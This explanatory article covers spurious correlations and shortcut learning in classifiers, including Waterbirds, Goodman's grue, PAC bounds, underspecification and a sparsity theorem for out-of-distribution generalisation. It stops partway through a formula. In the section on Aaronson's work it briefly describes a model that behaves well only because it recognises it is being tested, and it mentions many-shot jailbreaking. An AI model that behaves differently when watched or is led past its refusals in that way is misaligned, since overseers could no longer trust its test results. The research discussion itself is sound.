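# Spurious correlations in training data: whether a classifier learns the intended concept or a shortcut

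## What is a spurious correlation, and what does the cat-and-dog example show?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link in the training data between the right answer and some property of the input that the designers never meant the system to use. For example, most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a program that learns to recognise cows from photographs can score well by detecting grass. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that such a program fails on a cow standing on a beach. The problem is also called shortcut learning, dataset bias, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand human language but was reacting to the faces of his questioners.

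A spurious correlation can occur even when every picture is labeled correctly. For example, if "there is a cow" and "there is grass" are either both true or both false of nearly every picture, the labels alone give little reason to prefer one over the other.

### How a classifier is trained and tested

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a picture, and returns one label from a fixed list. To build one, engineers collect a training set of m pictures, each with a label. They choose a family of functions h with adjustable numbers in them (in a neural network these are the weights, often many millions), and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the average error on the training set small:

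(1/m) · Σ loss(h(picture i), label i)

The loss is higher when the answer is worse. This is ordinary training, technically called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The formula includes pictures, labels and answers, but it doesn't specify which properties of a picture h should use.

Before training, the engineers set aside a random part of the labelled pictures as a test set. The classifier's test accuracy is the share of these pictures that it classifies correctly. Because the split is random, the training and test pictures come from the same source, the training distribution, and statisticians call the test set i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). The pictures the classifier is used on later may come from a different source, with other cameras, places or backgrounds. Classifying those pictures correctly is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation.

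Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by whether they classify the training, test and out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures correctly. Many rules fail on the training pictures. Overfitting rules succeed on those but fail on the test pictures. A shortcut succeeds on both but fails on OOD pictures. The intended concept, which is the rule the designers wanted, succeeds on all three. A core feature is a property of the input that belongs to the intended concept, such as the animal's shape. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but isn't part of the intended concept, and a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. Often several rules fit the training data equally well, so something other than the data determines which one training produces. This is the method's inductive bias, and it can come from the design of the network or the details of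 the algorithm.

### One pixel in the corner

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) illustrates the problem with a single pixel. Engineers train a network to sort photos into cats and dogs, and it rarely errs on data like the training data. By accident, the top-left pixel is red in every training photo. The network then receives a photo in which that pixel is another colour (yellow in the paper, blue in the table below).

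Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is not. The designers want the network to compute x, but it could instead have learned x ⊕ y, the "exclusive or" (XOR) of x and y, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. In every training picture y = 0, so x ⊕ y equals x and the two rules agree. When y = 1, x ⊕ y equals 1 − x, so a network that learned x ⊕ y labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Aaronson and colleagues add that the two rules are nearly equally easy to represent in a neural network.

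They do not expect this to happen in practice. They count the example among the most trivial instances of OOD generalisation, where no one seriously thinks a working system would fail. They object that classical learning theory assumes identical training and test distributions, and so cannot explain why a system succeeds even in this easy case.

If the pixel's colour is allowed to vary during training, the same corner yields two more cases, and these behave quite differently. It helps to give all three a name:

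- Constant pixel: the pixel is red in every training picture.
- Perfect cue: the pixel is red in every picture of a cat and blue in every picture of a dog.
- 95% cue: the same pattern holds in 95% of the pictures of each animal and is reversed in the other 5%.

The table is for a training set in which half of the pictures show cats. The middle columns give the share of the training data in each cell, and the right-hand columns give the output of three candidate rules.

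| Picture | Constant pixel | Perfect cue | 95% cue | "Cat or dog" | "Cat XOR pixel colour" | Colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | 50% | 50% | 47.5% | cat | cat | cat |
| Cat, blue pixel | none | none | 2.5% | cat | dog | dog |
| Dog, red pixel | 50% | none | 2.5% | dog | dog | cat |
| Dog, blue pixel | none | 50% | 47.5% | dog | cat | dog |

A corner pixel that never changes colour in the training data cannot correlate with the label. The rival rule, "cat XOR pixel colour", is not a shortcut either, because it still requires telling cats from dogs before combining the result with the pixel's colour. The danger is an unnecessary dependence on the pixel that goes unnoticed until the pixel changes.

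If pixel colour matches the label in every training picture, the XOR rule no longer fits the training set, because it would label the blue-pixel dogs as cats. A network could still learn to classify by colour alone. It would then get the whole training set right without learning anything about animals. On later pictures with random colours it would be right half the time, and if the colours were swapped it would always be wrong.

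Counting the rules that fit each kind of training data shows how much the data leaves undetermined. A rule on two yes-or-no features gives one of two answers for each of four combinations, so there are sixteen possible rules. With the constant pixel, two combinations never appear, so four of the sixteen rules fit the data. With the perfect cue, a different two combinations are missing, so a different set of four rules fits. With the 95% cue, all four combinations appear, and only "cat or dog" fits every example.

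A few counterexamples would solve the problem if the network received only two yes-or-no features. Because it receives thousands of pixels, it can instead follow the colour in general and memorise the exceptions one by one. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found this pattern in models large enough to fit their training data perfectly. The models made no errors on the exceptional pictures in the training data, but they made more errors on new pictures of that kind than on any other kind.

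### What a preference for simple rules does

Suppose that, among the rules that fit, training favours the sparsest hypothesis, meaning the one that depends on the fewest parts of the input. This preference is a version of Occam's razor. With a constant pixel, training selects the intended concept, because "cat or dog" depends only on the pixels that show the animal, while the XOR rule depends on those plus one more in the corner. With a perfect cue, training selects the shortcut, because the colour rule depends on only one pixel, while recognising a cat takes a great many.

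So a result about one of these cases does not apply to the other. Aaronson and colleagues' theorem, which is based on the preference for sparse rules, is meant to explain cases like the constant pixel. The evidence that networks rely on easy cues concerns the perfect cue and the 95% cue, and does not show that a network will start to depend on a pixel that never varied.

A cue that holds for 95% of the training pictures involves a trade-off between simplicity and fit. Sagawa, Raghunathan and their co-authors suggest that large models lean towards whichever solution requires them to memorise the fewest examples. If the core feature is noisy, a model that relies on it must memorise many hard pictures to get a perfect score on the training set, while a model that relies on the cue may need to memorise only the 5% that are exceptions. The model may therefore learn the shortcut even though the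 training data include counterexamples.

These arguments depend on what counts as simple, which in turn depends on which features one takes as basic, a difficulty that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1946. It also depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network, in which every unit of a layer connects to every unit of the next, to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right, so position was a perfect cue. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around. Yet the position rule is not obviously simpler to state than "look at the shape", since it is an XOR of top or bottom with left or right. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small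 filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is a poor guide when the cue holds for most pictures. With the 95% cue, the colour rule scores 95% on a test set from the training distribution, although it ignores the animal altogether. Researchers therefore divide the pictures into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, which are simply the four cells of the table. The majority groups are those in which the correlation holds (red cats, blue dogs, so to speak), and the minority groups are those in which it is reversed. One then computes accuracy in each group separately and takes the minimum, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) puts the now standard definition:

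worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of Pr[h(picture) = label | picture in g]

For the colour rule this is 0%. For "cat or dog" it is 100%.

The best-known dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land, the smallest group. After ordinary training, a standard image network classified every training picture correctly. On test pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

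A worst-group accuracy of 60% is bad, but a network that used only the background would have scored zero on that group, so this one must have learned something about birds as well. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for a method that uses the group labels during training. Ordinary training therefore used too little of the information about the birds in the pictures.

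Researchers can measure worst-group accuracy only if they know which feature is suspect and have pictures from every group. If the cue perfectly predicts the label in the training distribution, no sample from it will contain pictures from the minority groups, so someone has to find or create them.

### Spurious relative to what?

The animal is the core feature and the pixel the spurious one only because the designers wanted to tell cats from dogs. If they had wanted a detector of red corners, the same data, in which the pixel always matches the animal, would have served just as well, and a network that learned to recognise cats would have learned the shortcut. Similarly, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that if the task were to classify bird images by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's features spurious.

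In statistics, "spurious" has a narrower sense. A correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arises by chance or because a third factor causes both variables. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12. More papers called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data (126), was not relevant to the task (104), could do harm (80), or was one a human would not use (53). A paper could fall into several of these categories. The criteria can conflict. The brightness of the night and the range of the tides both depend on the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious. Yet Bell and Wang observe that a model could use one to predict the other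 fairly well.

Sources also disagree about whether a perfect correlation can be spurious. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious correlation for attributes that occur with more than one label, which would exclude a perfect cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a correlation of strength one can be spurious too. The objection seems right, because designers who want a cat detector still want one when every cat in their data happens to have a red pixel, and a shortcut is hardest to notice in that case.

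Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as largely synonymous, though they note that "spurious" more often refers to features that slip into a poorly constructed dataset, and "shortcut" to features that a model picks up easily. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, instead reserves "spurious" for correlated features that the classifier actually uses. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes a more useful distinction. The spurious correlation is in the data, and a shortcut arises only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation, so a model can be trained on a dataset full of spurious correlations and still take no shortcut.

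### Why Aaronson cares about the pixel

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who spent two years on leave at OpenAI, came to the subject through AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend. In his talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, he argues that alignment is, from a certain perspective, a problem of OOD generalisation. Any model that a reputable company releases will presumably have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and would never assist in building biological weapons. It may go on to act accordingly after release, or it may have said so only because it recognised the test, and the test results are the same either way. The fact that the model is being tested resembles the constant pixel in the toy case, because it holds throughout testing and stops holding on release. The comparison is loose, since a model that hides its aims is doing something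 far more elaborate than an XOR with one pixel. But Aaronson's question applies to both models. He asks how anyone could begin to tell the cases apart without theorems about what a model does on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

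## Why can training data and test accuracy not settle which concept was learned?

Suppose a classifier receives n yes-or-no features, one of which has the same value in every training example. Of the 2^n possible inputs, the 2^(n−1) with the other value of that feature never occur in training. A rule can answer "cat" or "dog" on each of those without contradicting any training example. Every rule therefore belongs to a set of 2^(2^(n−1)) rules that agree on every input that can occur in training.

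A simple example has three binary features: snout length, ear shape and the colour of the corner pixel. The intended concept is "dog if the snout is long", a crude rule but adequate here. The corner pixel is red in every training picture. There are 8 possible inputs, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Four of the inputs occur in training, and 2^4 = 16 rules match the intended concept on all four, because a rule can give either label to each of the other four. The table shows three of the 16.

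| Snout | Ears | Pixel | In training? | Snout alone | Snout XOR pixel | Snout if pixel is red, otherwise ears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | upright | red | yes | cat | cat | cat |
| short | floppy | red | yes | cat | cat | cat |
| long | upright | red | yes | dog | dog | dog |
| long | floppy | red | yes | dog | dog | dog |
| short | upright | blue | no | cat | dog | cat |
| short | floppy | blue | no | cat | dog | dog |
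| long | upright | blue | no | dog | cat | cat |
| long | floppy | blue | no | dog | cat | dog |

On the lower four rows, the intended concept is always right, the XOR rule is always wrong, and each of the other fourteen rules is right on one to three rows. A vote among the sixteen rules that fit would tie on any picture with a blue pixel, because eight output "cat" and eight output "dog". With ten features instead of three, 2^512 rules would fit, or about 10^154.

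A test set drawn at random from the same pictures has the same gap, because the pixel is red in all of those pictures too. The sixteen rules therefore classify every test picture identically and have the same test accuracy, however many pictures from that source the test set contains.

Even without a constant pixel, a training set contains only a tiny fraction of all possible photographs, so an enormous number of rules fit it. Classifiers still work, and a random test set can check them because it samples the photographs the source will produce later. A rule that is wrong about many of those will probably make mistakes on the test set, and more data makes such a rule easier to catch. But if the source never produces a picture with a blue corner, no amount of data from it will catch a rule that is wrong only about those pictures.

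### Goodman's "grue"

Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction has the same structure. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he defines the word "grue" to apply to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far was green, and because it was examined before t, it was also grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", although the two hypotheses imply different colors for an emerald first examined after t.

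Under Goodman's definition, no emerald has to change colour to be grue. Emeralds found later only have to be blue. Many retellings, including the one by Aaronson and colleagues, instead have grue things change colour on a set date. Goodman's version is closer to the classifier's situation, where the later photographs are new ones rather than altered old ones.

"Examined before t" corresponds to the red pixel because it is true of everything in the evidence. If g is 1 for green and 0 for blue, and u is 0 for things examined before t and 1 for the rest, then a thing is grue exactly when g ⊕ u = 1, which is the XOR rule again.

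Goodman argues that "green" is simpler than "grue" only relative to our vocabulary, so Occam's razor can't favor "green" just because the definition of "grue" contains a date. He adds a companion word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition.

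### Describing the pictures another way

Aaronson and colleagues apply this reply to the pixel. Let x be the animal and y the pixel's colour, as before, and let z = x ⊕ y. Applying XOR with the same y twice changes nothing, so x = z ⊕ y. A learner whose basic features are x and y needs one feature to express "cat or dog" and two to express z. A learner whose basic features are z and y needs one feature for z and two for "cat or dog". Both learners have the same pictures and can express the same rules. If each picks the fitting rule with the fewest features, they pick different rules, which disagree on every picture without a red corner.

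The instruction "choose the simplest rule that fits" is therefore incomplete without a list of basic features. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution generalisation can succeed or fail depending on the method's inductive bias, even when the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the class of possible rules are all fixed.

A real network need not be as likely to learn z as x, because its input is pixels rather than x and z themselves. It has to compute both from many pixels, and z requires one more than x, the corner pixel. An engineer could make x the one that needs the extra pixel by re-encoding the pictures so that cats appeared as dogs and dogs as cats whenever the corner was not red, but no camera encodes pictures this way.

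Similarly, someone can see that an emerald is green without knowing the date, but has to know when it was first examined to tell whether it is grue. Goodman's own reason for preferring "green" was that it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions. Both reasons for preferring "green" come from outside the observations. The way a network receives its input suggests which features are basic for it, but whether training favours rules that are simple in those terms is an empirical question.

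### What the classical bound guarantees

Learning theory does have theorems that run from success on training examples to success on new ones. The simplest is about a finite class H of candidate rules, one of which is correct. Draw m labelled examples independently from a source D, and let the learner return any rule in H that gets all of them right. If

m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

then with probability at least 1 − δ the returned rule has an error rate of at most ε on new examples from D. Here |H| is the number of rules in the class and ln is the natural logarithm. The user chooses ε, the error rate to tolerate, and δ, the risk of an unlucky sample to accept. Textbooks call this result Occam's razor, which is also the title of a paper by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1987), because a smaller class of rules needs fewer examples. For the 256 rules on three features, 204 examples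 are enough for an error rate of at most 5% with 99% confidence.

To prove the bound, we call a rule bad if its error rate on D is above ε. A bad rule classifies a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them classifies all m examples correctly is below |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this to at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

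The proof's step from "bad" to "gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε" is valid only if the training examples come from the same distribution that defines the error rate. Suppose instead that the examples come from D, where the pixel is always red, and we measure the error on D′, where the pixel is never red. The XOR rule has an error rate of 100% on D′. But it gets each training example right with probability 1, so the probability that it fits all m examples is 1^m = 1, and no number of examples will eliminate it.

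*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), a later paper by the same four authors (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues), starts with the assumption that a single distribution P both generates the examples and defines the error. It extends the guarantee to many infinite classes by replacing ln|H| with a quantity based on the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. P can be any distribution, and the required sample size does not depend on it.

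Their introductory example is learning what counts as a "medium build" for a man, which they define as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". On a chart of height against weight, this is a rectangle. The learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the men labelled as medium, so it can misclassify only men who fall in the margin between its rectangle and the true one. By their formula, (4/ε) · ln(4/δ), a sample of 480 men is enough for a 5% error rate with 99% confidence in any population, as long as the rule is applied to the same population the sample came from. In a different population, a large share of the men might fall in that margin, where the rule would misclassify them.

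Testing a finished classifier is the same calculation with |H| = 1. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 test pictures, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on pictures from the same source is below 0.3%. The XOR rule would pass this test, and the conclusion would be correct, because its error rate on red-cornered pictures is zero. Conclusions about other pictures require an extra assumption. Aaronson and colleagues extend the bound to changed distributions by adding an assumption about the features the rules use.

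### Models with equal test accuracy

The counting argument shows that many rules fit the data, but not whether training can return more than one of them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined this question in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

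They distinguish this from cases where the spurious feature improves accuracy on the training distribution. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier trained on the photographs relied heavily on the ink. The doctors may have known things the photographs do not show. If so, a model needs the ink to get the best possible score, and we would expect every training run to learn to use it. In an underspecified problem, a model that learned the intended concept would score just as well as one that uses the shortcut, but the training procedure does nothing to select it.

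A standard model of epidemics gives a simple example. The number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β · (S/N) · I − I/D

where S is the number of people still susceptible, N is the population, β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is very close to 1 and the infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference and nothing else about the two numbers. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. In the model, the first pair leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of 1.5%. The ratio S/N is doing what the constant pixel does: it barely varies in the data, and the forecasts come apart when it starts to. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted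 such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting algorithm started.

For deep networks, the researchers trained the same model many times on the same data and changed only the random seed, which determines arbitrary choices such as the initial weights. They checked that the resulting models did about equally well on held-out data, then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular kind of behaviour. The image models classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and their stress tests used degraded copies of its pictures. The language models were versions of BERT, an early model with 340 million parameters. The researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five pretrained models twenty times.

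| Model and task | Models trained | Held-out result | Stress test | Stress-test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | 50 | 75.9% (s.d. 0.11 points) | pixelated pictures | 19.7% (s.d. 2.4 points) |
| BiT, a larger image model | 30 | 86.2% (s.d. 0.09 points) | altered contrast | 46.2% (s.d. 1.9 points) |
| BERT, similarity of two sentences | 100 | correlation with human scores 0.87 to 0.90 | reliance on gender stereotypes | 0.3 to 0.7 |
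| BERT, whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% | reliance on gender stereotypes | 0.26 to 0.51 |

The "s.d." is the standard deviation across models. The ResNet-50s' accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a model's ordinary test accuracy did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated pictures.

These image results are weaker evidence for underspecification than they may seem. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50s' average accuracy by about 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points. Most of the failure was common to all fifty models, so it must come from something they share, such as the data or the architecture. Choosing a better seed would have recovered very little of the lost accuracy.

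The language results bear more directly on shortcuts. In the similarity task, the researchers took sentences about many professions, such as "a doctor is walking", and compared a model's similarity ratings with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". They then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. A correlation near zero would mean that the model had not picked up this stereotype. Across the hundred models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to accuracy on the task. So the same data and training procedure produced models that relied on the cue to very different degrees, and a high score did not require relying on it heavily. The pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning seed, so someone who downloads a single pretrained model inherits part of the outcome.

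Underspecification affects linear models too. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any variant from such a cluster with little effect on accuracy, and each model used a different selection. The models performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance varied much more on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

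Their evidence from medical imaging is weaker. Ten models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina differed more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and this increase was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Ten models for skin conditions also varied in accuracy within skin types, but sampling noise could explain the variation for three of the four types tested. The researchers called the skin analysis exploratory.

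In a more recent example, the models differed by a deliberate training choice rather than a random seed. Aaronson and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2024 census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it to Texas. They varied how strongly training penalised the use of many input columns. On held-out Californians, the classifier scored 87.5% when it used about 102 columns and 87.6% when it used about 702. An engineer with only those two scores would have no reason to prefer the smaller model, but in Texas it scored 86.8% and the larger one 77.3%. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers encoded the data, since they set columns for categories that occur only in California to zero for every Texan, but the held-out California scores did not reveal that problem either.

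### Explanations after the fact

Researchers do not yet know how much a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on chance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists how far generalisation depends on the random initial weights among the open problems in its research agenda, *Learning Theory*. AISI also says that most explanations of failures outside the training distribution are "post-hoc stories", such as "the model latched onto a brittle shortcut", and not quantitative theories that could have predicted the failure. Its examples of such failures in large language models include the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer the question the other way round, and many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user overcomes a model's refusals by filling the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

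The complaint is fair for failures that people discover in finished systems. If a model breaks on some unusual input, people can nearly always find a property that the training data had and the new input lacks, and call the model's reliance on it a shortcut. This is easy because, by the counting argument, some rule fits the training data and makes any given pattern of mistakes on inputs that never occurred in training. The complaint has less force against experiments like Waterbirds, where the researchers planted the cue and knew before training which pictures would be at risk. Even there, they had to train the network to find out how many of those pictures it would get wrong. AISI asks for the simplest toy settings in which a given failure is the most probable way for a model to generalise. The constant pixel is about as simple as a setting can get, but hardly anyone expects the failure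 to happen there.

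## Can a preference for rules with few features guarantee the intended concept?

A preference for rules with few features can guarantee the intended concept under conditions that Aaronson and colleagues set out in a theorem. Roughly, the intended concept and the learned rule must each depend on few features, and the features that either one uses must behave the same way in the test distribution as in training. The other features may change in any way, so the theorem can cover a corner pixel that was red throughout training but is no longer red in the test distribution.

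In a small example based on Goodman's puzzle, each input has two features, the time t and a number e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. "Green" depends only on e, while "grue" depends on both. A learner restricted to rules on one feature therefore cannot return "grue", even if every training example dates from before the critical time.

### The conditions

Suppose n features describe each input. A rule is k-sparse if at most k of them, the same k for every input, are enough to compute its answer. Let f be the intended concept, h the learned rule, D the training distribution and D′ the test distribution. Let A be the set of features that f or h depends on, which has at most 2k members. The theorem assumes the following:

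- The concept f is k-sparse, and it gives the correct label for every input, in training and afterwards.
- The learner chooses from a class of k-sparse rules that includes f, and returns a rule h that fits all m training examples.
- The training examples are independent draws from D.
- D and D′ have the same joint distribution on A. Every combination of values of those features must be equally frequent in both, which is a stronger demand than a match on each feature separately.
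- The sample is large enough: m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε)).

Here d is the VC dimension of the rules available once the k features are fixed, and C is a constant the paper doesn't specify. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h that meets these conditions then has an error rate of at most ε on D′. The learner only has to find a rule with at most k features, even if it isn't the sparsest.

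The proof uses the fact that whether h and f disagree about a picture depends only on the features in A. If D and D′ have the same joint distribution on A, h and f disagree equally often under both, so the error on D′ equals the error on D. The classical bound on the error on D therefore also holds for D′.

The rest of the proof bounds how much the VC dimension can grow when we don't know in advance which k features matter. There are at most n^k ways to choose k of the n features, and each choice gives a class of rules. Aaronson and colleagues show that the union of M classes, each with VC dimension at most d, has VC dimension at most 4d + 10 ln M. If the union can produce all 2^N patterns of answers on N inputs, at least one of the M classes must produce at least 2^N/M of them, and Sauer's lemma rules that out when N is large. With M = n^k, the bound is 4d + 10k ln n, so it grows only logarithmically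 with the number of features.

### A worked example

For yes-or-no features one can skip the unspecified constant and count rules directly. Take k = 3 and n = 10,000. There are about 1.67 × 10^11 ways to choose three features, and 2^8 = 256 rules for each choice, so the class has at most 4.3 × 10^13 rules. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the bound for finite classes gives

m ≥ (31.4 + 4.6)/0.01 ≈ 3,600 examples.

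If the engineers knew which three features mattered, 1,016 examples would be enough. Raising the number of features from 10,000 to a million requires only about 1,400 more examples, as long as the rule may use only three of them.

Requiring an exact match on A is strict, so Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates some change. For yes-or-no features, if no combination of values of the features in A is more than c times as frequent in the test distribution as in training, the test error is at most cε. With c = 2, the 3,600 examples guarantee an error of at most 2%, and about 7,200 examples restore the 1% guarantee.

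If the corner pixel was constant in training and belongs to A, then some combinations in the test distribution never occurred in training, so c is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The paper's own condition is slightly less strict. It uses a weight ratio, the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability over all events with test probability at least ε. If only 0.5% of the later pictures have a blue corner, and nothing else changes, the weight ratio at ε = 0.01 is still about one half, and about 7,200 examples guarantee at most 1% error even for a rule that uses the pixel. The rule may get every blue-cornered picture wrong, but those pictures add at most 0.5 percentage points to its error.

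Without the restriction to A, none of this would help with the pixel. If every later picture has a blue corner, none of them could have appeared in training, so a comparison of whole pictures finds no overlap. Aaronson and colleagues criticize an older theory of domain adaptation by Shai Ben-David and others for the same reason. That theory bounds the test error using a measure of how well rules in the class can distinguish the training and test distributions. A rule that uses the corner pixel distinguishes them perfectly, so the bound becomes useless even though the change should be harmless.

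### The three kinds of training data

Suppose three features determine whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and the corner pixel is not one of them. In the later pictures, the corner is red or blue at random, regardless of the animal, and nothing else has changed. The learner sees 3,600 examples and returns the rule that fits them with the fewest features.

| Training data | Sparsest rule that fits | Is the pixel in A? | c | Guaranteed error |
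|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pixel | uses at most three features, not the pixel | no | 1 | 1% |
| Perfect cue | colour alone | yes | infinite | none (the real error is 50%) |
| 95% cue | uses at most three features, perhaps including the pixel | perhaps | 1 or 10 | 1% or 10% |

When the corner pixel is constant in the training data, the sparsest rule that fits the data never uses it. If a rule fits the data and uses the pixel, replacing the pixel with the fixed value "red" gives a rule that fits equally well with one feature fewer. This argument requires the learner to minimise the number of features. If the learner only has to stay below a limit of four, it can choose the XOR rule, which fits the data perfectly but gets every blue-cornered picture wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the XOR rule puts the pixel into A.

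Choosing the sparsest rule protects against more than deleting every pixel that never varies in training. Suppose two pixels are each sometimes blue in training but never both at once. A rule could then reverse its answer when both are blue. Deleting constant pixels would not prevent this, because both pixels vary, but the sparsest rule would leave them out.

A preference for rules with few features can't guarantee the intended concept when a red corner perfectly predicts cats in training, because the colour rule needs only one feature. More data from the same source won't change the learner's choice. The problem is visible only in the joint distribution of cats and red corners, which changes after training. Half the pictures show cats and half have red corners both in training and later, so checking each feature separately doesn't reveal the change.

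With the 95% cue, the colour rule makes about 180 mistakes on the 3,600 examples, so a learner that requires a perfect fit rejects it. A sparse learner also cannot memorise the exceptions as a large network can, because a rule on three yes-or-no features distinguishes only eight kinds of picture. The learned rule might still use the pixel slightly. Here c is 10, because 5% of the cats have blue corners in training and 50% do later.

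Much of this depends on whether a sparse rule fits the data perfectly. With noisy labels there may be no such rule, and the learner has to balance the number of mistakes against the number of features. If its preference for few features is strong enough, it will again choose the colour rule, which uses one feature and has 5% error.

Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to noisy labels, which learning theorists call the agnostic case. If the distributions match on A, the test error is at most opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves on the training distribution, and λ is the error of one fixed reference rule on the training distribution plus its error on the test distribution. If 2% of labels are wrong at random in both distributions, opt is 2% and λ is 4%, so the test error is at most 6% + ε. The required sample size grows with 1/ε², compared with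 roughly 1/ε without noise.

The difficulty with the 95% cue is in the λ term. Suppose the class contains only rules on the corner pixel, and the colour rule is the reference. The pixel is red half the time in both distributions, so the distributions match on A. But λ is 5% + 50%, so the bound is 60% + ε, which is true but useless. The bound also can't be calculated from the training data alone, because λ includes an error on the test distribution.

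### From single features to directions

Counting features makes sense only if the features mean something one by one. In a modern network the first layer usually mixes its inputs with a matrix of weights, so the relevant information may lie in combinations of pixels. For this reason Aaronson and colleagues also study subspace juntas, rules of the form

f(x) = g(Wx),

where x is a list of n real numbers and W is a matrix with k rows. Each row is a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs, and g sees only the k sums. An ordinary k-sparse rule is the special case where each row picks out a single feature. The theorem carries over almost word for word. A is now the space spanned by the directions of both rules, and the two distributions have to match after projection onto A.

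The sample size is harder to bound, because there are infinitely many directions to search. It can be unbounded even with a single fixed function g. Let g(z) be 1 when z, rounded down, is odd, and 0 otherwise. As a class of one rule, g has VC dimension 0. Now suppose the learner can choose the direction, and the inputs lie on a line at distances 2, 4 and 8 from the origin. The learner can get the answers 1, 0, 1 by reading them as the binary fraction 0.101, which is 0.625, and choosing a direction whose cosine with the line is 0.625. The projections are then 1.25, 2.5 and 5, which round down to 1, 2 and 5, or odd, even, odd. The same method produces any pattern on any number of inputs spaced this way, so the VC dimension is infinite and no sample is large enough.

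The paper avoids this by restricting g to yes-or-no combinations of t polynomial inequalities of degree at most ℓ. This still covers networks built from ReLU units, the common type that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through. The VC dimension is then at most

2 · (kn + t · C(k+ℓ, ℓ)) · log₂(12t(ℓ+1)),

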